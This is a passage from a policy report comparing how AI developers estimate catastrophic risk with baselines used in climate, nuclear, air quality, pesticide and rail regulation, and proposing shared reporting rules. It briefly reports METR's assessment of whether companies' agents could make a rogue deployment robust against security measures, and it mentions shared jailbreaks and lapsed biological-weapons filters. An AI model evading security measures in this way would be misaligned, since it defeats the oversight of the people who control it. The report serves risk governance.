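| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Cleaner cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power | no statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | no statistically significant reduction |

West is also an author of this paper, so the two papers are not fully independent. Its estimate for deforestation is four times the 6% that he and his colleagues found in their own sample, which suggests the percentage depends heavily on the projects and methods. Both papers still find that most of the claimed reductions did not happen.

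Part of the carbon market has accepted the criticism of renewable energy credits. In August 2024, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality standards for credits, refused its label to credits issued under eight existing methods for renewable energy projects because it judged that the methods did not test additionality rigorously enough. As in the earlier example, many wind farms would have been built without the credits.

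### Coal that another mine would supply

Coal companies and some governments have used a different baseline to argue that a new mine adds nothing to emissions. They say that if regulators block the mine, customers will burn the same amount of coal from somewhere else. Economists call this assumption perfect substitution, and the argument for going ahead with a dangerous AI system starts from it too.

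In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a US appeals court considered leases for about two billion tons of coal in Wyoming. The leases would extend the life of two mines that supplied about a fifth of the country's coal. The Bureau had concluded that refusing them would not change national emissions, because other mines would replace the lost coal.

The court called that assumption "irrational" because removing so much coal from the market would raise its price, and some power companies would then switch to other fuels. The Bureau had also given no data to support perfect substitution, though the court did not deny that other mines would replace some of the coal. The court sent the decision back for a better analysis but did not cancel the leases.

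If other mines replace 80% of a mine's output, blocking the mine still prevents a fifth of the emissions, assuming nothing else replaces the remaining coal. In the invented AI case, rivals would replace 0.25 of the developer's 0.3 percentage points of risk, or about 83%. By the same reasoning, the developer must justify that percentage rather than round it up to 100%.

An Australian judge went further in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019). The company wanted to open a mine in New South Wales to supply coal for making steel, and argued that steelmakers would otherwise get their coal from other mines. Chief Judge Brian Preston found no adequate evidence that this would happen. He added that even if another mine might cause the same harm, that would not be a reason to approve this one. He refused the mine because of its effects on the landscape and the local community as well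 as on the climate.

Preston's second point resembles Krueger's argument about the careless laboratories. Preston objected to the excuse itself, and that objection would still apply if the company had proved that other mines would supply the coal. The American court objected only to the lack of evidence, so an agency could in principle satisfy it with a better economic model.

A court in another Australian state, Queensland, had reached a different result in *Coast and Country Association of Queensland v Smith* (2016), which concerned a very large proposed coal mine called Alpha. A lower court had found that the mine would not increase global emissions, because without it power stations would burn the same amount of coal from other sources. The Queensland Court of Appeal let that decision stand. It was reviewing the decision for legal error and did not have to decide whether the finding about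 the coal market was correct.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A developer's portfolio risk is like an emissions inventory, because it covers only the company's own systems and subtracts nothing. Claiming that the developer makes everyone else safer is like claiming avoided emissions. Suppose the developer with 0.3 percentage points of portfolio risk also prevents 0.15 points elsewhere through its safety research. Under the climate rules, it would publish the 0.3 and, separately, the 0.15 with its baseline. A reader who did not believe the second figure would still have the first, whereas a net figure of 0.15 would hide both.

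The incentives are also similar. Forest developers earn more if they predict heavy deforestation, and an AI developer can more easily justify its work if it predicts reckless rivals. These incentives can bias a baseline even when the developer is honest. WRI also found that no company considered how its products might raise emissions. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they count the ways they make rivals safer but not the ways they speed rivals up.

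The window manufacturer can calculate much of its inventory from the fuel and electricity it has used, and auditors can check the result. An AI developer has no such records to work from, and even its 0.3 points are an estimate of something that has never happened. Keeping the two figures apart is still useful, but it separates a guess about the developer's own systems from a guess about everyone's, whereas for emissions it largely separates a measurement from a guess.

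Companies' Scope 1 emissions can be added together because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever company emits it, and one company's emissions don't cancel another's. The probabilities of catastrophe from different AI developers generally can't be added in this way, because the developers' risks overlap or depend on one another.

Inflated baselines would also be much harder to detect in AI. West and colleagues could compare deforestation in 26 projects with deforestation in similar forests elsewhere. Researchers can't observe an otherwise similar AI industry in which a particular developer stopped, and when a catastrophe doesn't happen, there is no record of who prevented it. Most of the carbon credits that researchers have been able to check did not represent real reductions, so it would be unwise to trust developers' claims about prevented catastrophes more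 just because nobody can check them.

The developers' case is stronger than the coal companies' in one respect. Replacing a mine's output means digging more coal elsewhere, usually at a higher cost, which is why the American court expected a higher price to reduce demand. A model with published weights can serve any number of additional users without more production by its developer, so near-perfect substitution is plausible for well-informed attackers who can run an equally capable open model. It is less plausible for the development of new frontier models, which requires scarce chips and researchers. If a developer stopped, rivals might hire some of its researchers and buy some of its computing power, but how much of its work they would replace is an empirical question, as it was for coal.

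## How other safety rules limit both the increase and the total

The greenhouse gas rules specify how companies report two figures but do not limit either. American nuclear and air quality regulators limit both how much a company may add and how high the total may go. Pesticide regulators set only a single limit on the total from all uses. European transport regulators apply a relative test without limiting the total, but its baseline works very differently from a competitor baseline.

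### Changes to nuclear plants

Operators of American nuclear plants need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for many changes, such as testing certain equipment less often. They can support a request with a probabilistic risk assessment that follows the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the reactor core.

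| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Will the NRC consider the change? |
|---|---|
| none, or a decrease | yes |
| below 1 in a million ("very small") | yes, normally without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 in a million | only if the plant's total is below 100 in a million |
| above 10 in a million | not normally |

The operator must also pass a second test, for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can take shelter or leave. Each limit in this test is one-tenth of the corresponding limit in the first.

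The limit on the increase can block a change that the limit on the total would allow, and vice versa. Suppose two plants each want to make a change that would add 3 in a million to their core damage frequency. The first plant's total is 40 in a million, so the change would bring it to 43 and the NRC could consider it. The second plant's total is 120 in a million, so the same change fails. A third plant with a total of 10 in a million could not normally add 20, even though its new total of 30 would still be lower than the first plant's.

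The NRC derived the limit on the total from safety goals that set the acceptable risk from a plant at 0.1% of the other risks people face, so the limit does not depend on how safe other plants are. The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory have allowed larger increases, but it chose not to because the estimates are uncertain and new safety issues keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

The NRC calls the figures in the table "indicative", so they are less rigid than they look. It examines requests more closely as they approach a limit, and also requires the plant to keep several independent layers of protection. Operators do not have to use this method if they can justify a change in another way.

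### How the NRC tracks successive changes

The "very small" category could allow risk creep. If a plant's total is 95 in a million and its operator makes ten changes that each add 0.9, the total rises to 104, but each change is small enough that the operator doesn't have to calculate the total. The NRC expects an operator to look for ways to reduce the risk if there are signs that the total is "considerably higher" than 100, but 104 might not qualify.

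The main protection is therefore the record of earlier changes. Ideally, the risk assessment for each new request already includes the effects of all previous ones. If it doesn't, the operator has to submit a list of the changes it has sent to the NRC but not yet added to its model. The list gives each change's calculated effect, the equipment involved, and any promises the operator made to justify the change. An operator close to a limit also has to report the trend in its plant's total risk.

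An operator can combine related changes in one request, even if some raise the risk and others lower it. But it has to estimate the effect of each change separately, and it should not offset a higher risk from fairly common events with a lower risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes. The NRC accepts a net figure, which the greenhouse gas rules do not, but the separate estimates let its reviewers see what the operator has subtracted.

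In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting operators make a change without prior approval if risk figures show that it does not cause a "more than minimal increase". Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) says that under the proposed limits, the change must add less than 0.5 in a million and the total must stay below 100 in a million. The operator would therefore need to know its total even for changes half the size of those that now normally don't require calculating it. The committee, which advises the NRC, supported the proposal in general but recommended that early audits check how operators judge their safety margins and layers of protection, because those judgements are largely qualitative.

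Neither the guide nor the proposed limits cap the risk from all plants together. If a country had 90 reactors, each at the limit of 100 in a million a year, the chance of core damage in at least one of them would be about 0.9% a year. Doubling the number of reactors would roughly double that chance without breaking any plant's limit. The rule is therefore a model for limiting the total risk from one developer's portfolio, but not from the whole industry.

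### A shared allowance for air pollution

The American programme for Prevention of Significant Deterioration comes closer to an industry-wide limit. It protects areas where the air is cleaner than national standards require. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information* (2015) describes the national standard as a "ceiling" on the concentration of a pollutant. The programme adds a second limit, called an increment, on how far the concentration may rise above a baseline.

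In each area, the baseline is the air quality on the date of the first complete permit application for a large new source of the pollutant. After that date, every source's additional pollution counts towards the same increment. Construction at large plants counts from an earlier fixed date, so a company cannot escape the limit by building just before the first application.

For nitrogen dioxide, the increment for the annual average concentration is 25 micrograms per cubic metre in most areas and 2.5 in the most strictly protected ones, such as large national parks. If an ordinary area has a baseline of 40 and the ceiling is 100, the concentration may rise to 65. If one factory adds 15, only 10 of the shared increment is left, so a second factory that would add 12 cannot get a permit as planned, even though it would add less than the first and the total of 67 would be far below the ceiling.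 In an area with a baseline of 85, the ceiling would limit the increase to 15, less than the increment allows.

If the increment is used up, a factory has to reduce its planned emissions or other sources have to reduce theirs. State governments, which issue most of the permits, cannot freely relax their own rules to make room. Under the federal regulations on eCFR, a state whose plan revision would worsen the air has to show that the change will not contribute to exceeding an increment.

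The same arrangement would stop risk creep in the earlier example of ten AI releases that each add 0.1 percentage points to a baseline of 0.5%. With a shared increment of 0.5 points, regulators would refuse the sixth release, even though it adds no more than the first. However, the result would depend heavily on when regulators set the baseline. If they set it after the fifth release, when the total was already 1.0%, the remaining five would fit within the increment and all ten would be allowed.

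These rules also have to specify which contributions are too small to count. When EPA added increments for fine particles in 2010, it included "significant impact levels" as a screening tool, according to EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers*. Screening saves work, but if an agency omits every source below the level from its sum, enough small sources could use up the increment unrecorded.

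### The pesticide risk cup

Pesticide regulators start from an empty "risk cup" instead of a baseline. Washington State University's *Pesticide Tolerances and the Risk Cup* explains that the brim is the reference dose, the amount of a pesticide that a person can take in every day for a lifetime without expected harm. Until 1996, regulators counted only residues in food. They now also count exposure from drinking water and use around the home, and once these exposures together reach the brim, regulators allow no more exposure.

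Suppose a pesticide's residues in food fill 75% of the cup, and drinking water and lawn treatments fill 10% each. The manufacturer wants to sell the pesticide for use on grapes, which would add 8%. The total would be 103%, so the regulator would refuse, even though grapes would contribute less than any existing category. If the manufacturer gave up lawn treatments, the total would be 93% and the new use would fit.

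Different companies' products can also share a limit. *The Food Quality Protection Act* (Weinstein, Holmstead and colleagues, 1998) explains that the law requires EPA to consider the cumulative effects of pesticides that harm the body through a common mechanism. A manufacturer therefore cannot treat its own pesticide as safe just because it adds little to the risk from a rival's similar one. If the two together exceed the limit, EPA has to deal with both.

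If nobody has measured the residues from a new pesticide, EPA cautiously assumes that they will be as high as the manufacturer's proposed legal maximum. This gives the manufacturer a reason to collect better data, since lower measured residues would leave more room under the limit on total exposure.

Congress allowed an exception for some pesticides already in use. Regulators can accept more risk if a pesticide protects consumers from a greater danger or prevents a significant disruption to the food supply, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. Even then, for harms such as cancer that may have no safe dose, the yearly risk cannot exceed ten times the usual limit. Anthropic's policy also lets the company weigh benefits when it defends going ahead with a risky model, but sets no such upper limit.

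### Why the rail baseline can only tighten

European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB (French for "globalement au moins aussi bon", or "overall at least as good"). As Williams and colleagues describe it, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Like a competitor baseline, this test is purely relative, but it compares the new system with the best existing one.

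Suppose the safest existing railway of a certain type has 4 serious accidents per billion passenger-kilometres, and an older one has 6. A new railway may have at most 4. If it achieves 3, the next one may have at most 3. No approval can raise the baseline, because a railway more dangerous than the safest existing one would not get approval. With a competitor baseline, the operator of the railway with 3 accidents could cite the one with 6 to justify relaxing its precautions.

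OpenAI's framework might let it weaken its safeguards almost to the level of a less careful rival's, whereas GAMAB would require the rival's next comparable model to be as safe as OpenAI's. The rule for "similarly safe or safer" models in the EU's Code of Practice is closer to GAMAB, but it does not require the reference model to be the safest one available.

GAMAB still doesn't limit the total risk. Twenty new railways that are each as safe as the best existing one would all pass the test, but the yearly number of accidents would rise with traffic. The principle also requires a comparable existing system, and there may not be one for an AI model with a new capability. Because the test concerns overall safety, a new system can be worse in one respect if it is sufficiently better in another.

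Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They know of one field, biosecurity, where similar reasoning sometimes appears, since experts may consider the risk from one more laboratory relatively low if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories operate under strict oversight that frontier AI developers do not face.

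### What frontier AI would need to copy these rules

| Rule | Who sets the baseline | Who keeps the sum | What happens when the allowance runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | each plant's current risk is its baseline, and the NRC sets the limits | the operator, and the NRC reviews it | the NRC considers only very small increases and expects efforts to reduce the total |
| Air quality | federal rules, with a date that usually depends on the first large application in an area | the permitting agency, usually a state's | new sources have to pollute less, or existing ones have to make room |
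| Pesticides | nobody, since the cup starts empty, and EPA sets the brim | EPA | EPA allows no new use unless another shrinks |
| GAMAB | whoever built the safest existing system | nobody | there is no allowance to use up |

AI developers and regulators have no agreed metric to put in such a table. Core damage frequency is useful partly because the NRC can use it as a substitute for the risk of fatal cancer. Estimating deaths directly would require further analysis with its own uncertainties. AI has no widely accepted intermediate event of this kind, and nobody can add up verbal ratings or capability thresholds.

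No regulator adds up the risk from all developers' models. The EU's AI Office probably comes closest, because it receives reports from several developers, but each developer can choose its own baseline and scale. Even if the reports gave numbers, a regulator couldn't simply add them, as it can with pollution from two chimneys, and would have to estimate the risk from all the models together. To enforce a limit on the total, it would also need the power to refuse a release once that limit was reached.

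For AI, the hardest thing to supply is a measured starting total. Air quality agencies can measure pollution, and nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail. Estimates of AI risk differ so much that people could not agree whether any allowance was left. Suppose regulators set a very lenient limit of a 5% chance of catastrophe over the next decade. The experts cited by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance at 2% by mid-century, so they would think much of the allowance was left. Hubinger, whose estimate for the decade is above 10%, would think the industry had already used more than twice its allowance.

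Nuclear regulators do not have a complete estimate of total risk either. The NRC acknowledges that analysts cannot yet calculate how an organisation's performance affects a plant's risk, and that the size of anything they leave out is difficult or impossible to determine. The lapse in Anthropic's biological weapons filters was a failure of organisational performance. The NRC therefore requires layers of protection that do not depend on the estimate being right, and demands more evidence as a plant approaches its limits. AI regulators could adopt both practices before they have a reliable estimate of total risk, but they could not yet say how close a developer is to a limit.

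## Reporting rules that would make AI risk estimates comparable

Regulators could not enforce such limits on AI developers today, because developers' estimates measure different things. Even without limits, common reporting rules would let readers compare companies and see whether total risk is rising. No single figure suits every purpose, so the rules have to specify which figures developers report.

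### Which figure suits which decision

In the earlier example of three developers whose models are substitutes, suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1% without AI and 5% if attackers can use any one of the models.

| Decision | Figure it needs | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release or withdraw one developer's models | withdrawal marginal risk | 0 points |
| What precautions a developer owes the public | portfolio risk | about 1.3 points, if attackers are equally likely to choose each model |
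| Whether society should accept the risk from AI | industry-wide risk | 4 points |

The figure of 0 points is correct for the first decision if rivals do not react, but it does not excuse weak safeguards. A carmaker that sells cars with faulty brakes cannot defend itself by saying its customers would otherwise have bought another car with faulty brakes. It is responsible for the harm its own cars may do, just as an AI developer is responsible for its portfolio risk.

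A government can act on all three developers at once, so it needs to know about the 4 points. If it relied on the withdrawal figures, which show no added risk from each developer, it might conclude that AI adds no risk.

### One set of filings under five rules

Suppose all three developers file honest reports on the same day.

| Rule | Each developer's entry | Sum of the entries | Can a reader see the 4 points? |
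|---|---|---|---|
| Name the baseline and its date | 0 points, compared with rivals' models available on 1 December 2026 | 0 points | no |
| Use a fixed no-AI baseline set by an outside body | 4 points | 12 points | yes |
| Report the total beside the difference | 5% in total, 0 points added | 15% and 0 points | no, because the 5% includes the risk without AI |
| Report the risk from AI if every developer acted as this one does | 4 points | 12 points | yes |
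| Let a third party combine the filings | data on capabilities, safeguards and use | none, because the third party estimates the combined risk | yes, in the third party's report |

None of the sums equals 4 points, but one more entry would fix the third rule. If each developer reported a risk of 1% without AI, 5% now and 5% if that developer withdrew, readers could work out that AI adds 4 points and that a single developer's withdrawal would remove none of them.

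The rules also give developers different incentives. Suppose one developer builds safeguards that no attacker can get around. The chance of an attack stays at 5%, because attackers use the other two models. The developer's withdrawal marginal risk also stays at 0, so that figure doesn't reflect the improvement, but its entry under the fourth rule falls from 4 points to 0. If the other two developers did the same, the chance of an attack would return to 1%.

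### Naming and fixing the baseline

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) supports Chen and Alaga's advice to name the baseline. The memo recommends that future standards require developers to define the risk they are assessing and, if it is marginal, state the baseline. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues also ask developers to explain how they combine results from different methods, and to publish assessments under clear rules about redactions.

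A developer could still choose a baseline date that lowers its estimate. The first of the three to release a model would report 4 points if its baseline were the day before that release. In its next report, it could move the baseline to a date when its rivals' models were also available and report 0. To prevent this, a developer that changes its baseline should also have to report its new estimate against the old one.

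Two reports can use the same baseline and still describe different harms. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats, while separate documents address the definition in California's SB 53. Anthropic could therefore correctly give the same models two different ratings, one under each definition.

Surveys of experts probably have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every kind and above 10% for five of them. The experts cited by the Forecasting Research Institute gave AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030. The gap is so large that the two groups probably had different outcomes in mind, though they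 may also disagree about the risk.

Verbal ratings need definitions too. Stelling and colleagues criticise companies for using words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without tying them to measurable conditions. A shared reporting form could give each word a range, such as 0.1% to 1% a year for "low".

If an outside body set a fixed baseline, developers could no longer choose its date, and reviewers could compare predictions with events. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts ten times the baseline damage while real-world harm stays the same from year to year, which tells reviewers to re-examine the model. This check would work much better for cyberattacks, which are common, than for pandemics.

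The body would have to publish the baseline's level of risk as well as its date. Otherwise, a developer could put the chance of an attack without AI at 3% rather than 1%, and report 2 added points instead of 4. The body would also have to specify which models to include in the comparison. If the baseline is a world without AI, the careful developer's model alone adds no risk once it has perfect safeguards, but the present world is still 4 points riskier than that baseline.

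It is unclear who would do this work. Ziosi and colleagues assign the problem of comparing risks and detecting their accumulation to developers, researchers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations. They classify the problem as a shortcoming in implementation, not a lack of scientific consensus. That classification seems optimistic, because people could agree to use 2023 as the baseline and still disagree about how risky the world was then.

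*America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) argues that the United States has no reliable way to measure frontier AI risk and no institution built to do it. The nearest candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that CAISI cannot require companies to report incidents and that the government redirected it towards standards and innovation in 2025. But CAISI would not need power over companies to publish a baseline that they could adopt voluntarily.

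### Reporting a total

Anthropic's policy already requires an estimate of absolute risk for each threat, and thezvi praises the August 2026 report for covering both absolute and marginal risk. But "report the total" is too vague to be a rule for all developers, because a developer in the example could call any of three figures the total: the 5% chance of an attack, the 4 percentage points from AI, or the 1.3 percentage points from its own models.

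Under the fourth rule, every developer would estimate "absolute" risk as Anthropic defines it, which is the risk from an industry made up of developers like the one reporting. How close this estimate comes to the actual total risk depends on how the developers' risks combine.

| Case | Entries under the fourth rule | Real risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical substitutes | 4, 4 and 4 points | 4 points |
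| Two independent risks of 30% and 10% | 51% and 19% | 37% |
| A capable model with strong safeguards and a weak model with poor ones, dangerous only together | 0 and 0 points | 4 points |

In the middle case, a reader with both entries knows that the real figure lies between them. The rule fails completely in the last case, where attackers can combine the two developers' models. Both developers can still honestly report no risk, because there would be no poorly protected model if every developer were like the careful one, and no capable model if every developer were like the careless one.

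A developer could also lower its entry by imagining a smaller industry, so the form would have to specify how many developers to assume.

### Combining the filings

Finding dangerous combinations of models, or a flaw that several companies share, requires data from all the companies involved. METR has come closest to collecting such data. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company separately and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry's risk from loss of control.

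The Frontier Risk Report for early 2026 was the pilot. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, but no company had the right to approve the public report. METR concluded that the companies' agents could not yet make a rogue deployment highly robust against security measures, but expected them to become substantially more capable of this within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

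METR acknowledges weaknesses in the pilot. A company could drop out unannounced if it had not yet approved the release of its information. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant.

A developer that leaves the reporting without notice could badly distort a numerical total. If three developers have independent risks of 10% each and one leaves, the published total would fall from 27.1% to 19%, and readers would not know why. If the models are substitutes, the total would still be right. A third party should therefore at least name the developers that its total covers.

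Mehta proposes a more permanent system, modelled on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A government clearinghouse would receive standard reports on the models that companies use internally. It would look for weaknesses that companies share, such as the same type of jailbreak working on two companies' models in one reporting period. This would help with the hardest part of combining estimates, which is judging how much the developers' risks overlap.

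The clearinghouse would also score each model by multiplying its training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for autonomy and one for reach, and then aggregate the scores across companies. Mehta measures autonomy against the most autonomous system so far and reach against the most widely deployed one, which brings back a moving baseline. If the leading system became twice as autonomous, its factor would stay at 1, while an unchanged model's would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The aggregate could therefore miss much of the growth in autonomy. Mehta thinks it is appropriate for the scale to move with the industry, and would also track trends on standard tests, which might catch some of what the scores miss.

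Mehta also suggests that each company publish its own score beside one calculated by a standard method, which would make biased estimates easier to spot. Banking regulators go further and set a floor, so that a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets cannot count for less than 72.5% of the standard estimate. If AI regulators applied the same floor to the three developers, and the standard method gave 4 points, a developer whose own method gave 1 point would have to report at least 2.9. The floor limits how much a company can gain from favourable assumptions, but does not help if the standard method is wrong.

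Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, deciding which ones must analyse their risks and whose safety arguments are adequate. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed that governments require developers to use external evaluators and to disclose results, risks and incidents on an ongoing basis. These disclosures would supply much of the data, but someone would still have to combine them.

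In their October 2025 brief, Williams and colleagues promised more briefs on what industry and governments could do about competitor baselines. Two of them returned to the subject in GovAI's 2026 review of Anthropic's new policy. They noted that Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that companies are expected to report under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. A shared form might therefore require little extra work. They also suggested that Anthropic commit to working with new review organisations, since people would be more likely to set them up if they were promised a customer.

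The third party that keeps the total will have to correct old entries. When Anthropic found that its biological weapons filters had been off for contractors, it revised the risk rating in its February report. According to The Next Web, it also said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. The third party would then have to recalculate the total for February and widen its range for every later date.

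### Confidential data, competition law and liability

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information from one another. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact trade secrets, personal information, and details that could help someone cause harm. If each developer gave its data only to a third party, its rivals would not have to see it. Mehta would also exclude model weights, user data, and commercially sensitive details from the reports.

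When there are only a few developers, however, the total can reveal a developer's confidential estimate. Suppose a third party publishes a total of 37% for two developers with independent risks. If one knows its own risk is 30%, it can calculate that the other's is 10% (1 − 0.63/0.7). Publishing the total as a broad range would make this calculation much less precise, but it would also make small changes harder to see.

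Some developers may also distrust a government that holds their data. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities or punish companies that fall out of political favour. His proposed protections include legal limits on how officials use the data, an oversight board with seats for companies and civil society, and a date on which the system would expire unless the legislature renewed it.

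Competition law is another obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share information about their safeguards privately, but this can raise antitrust concerns between rivals, particularly if the information covers release dates or other commercial plans. An agreement to delay products could raise more serious concerns, even if its purpose is safety. The legal risk is probably lower if each developer reports to an independent body that returns only the combined result, and lower still if a law requires the reports. A shared no-AI baseline should be the easiest part to agree on, because it contains no confidential company data.

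Developers may also fear that victims will cite a high estimate in court as proof that the harm was foreseeable. Williams and colleagues see this danger in acknowledging any risk. A developer may find it especially awkward to estimate the risk from an industry made up of developers like itself, because that estimate describes its own practices. It might respond by choosing the lowest number it can defend or the vaguest word the rules permit.

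A legislature could reduce this fear by barring courts from treating a filed estimate as an admission of fault. Victims should still be able to use the underlying test results and safety records, since otherwise a company could protect damaging evidence by including it in a filing. Alternatively, developers could report only facts about their own models and let a third party estimate the total risk. No company would then have to publish the 5% itself, but the third party would need enough access to check the facts behind it.
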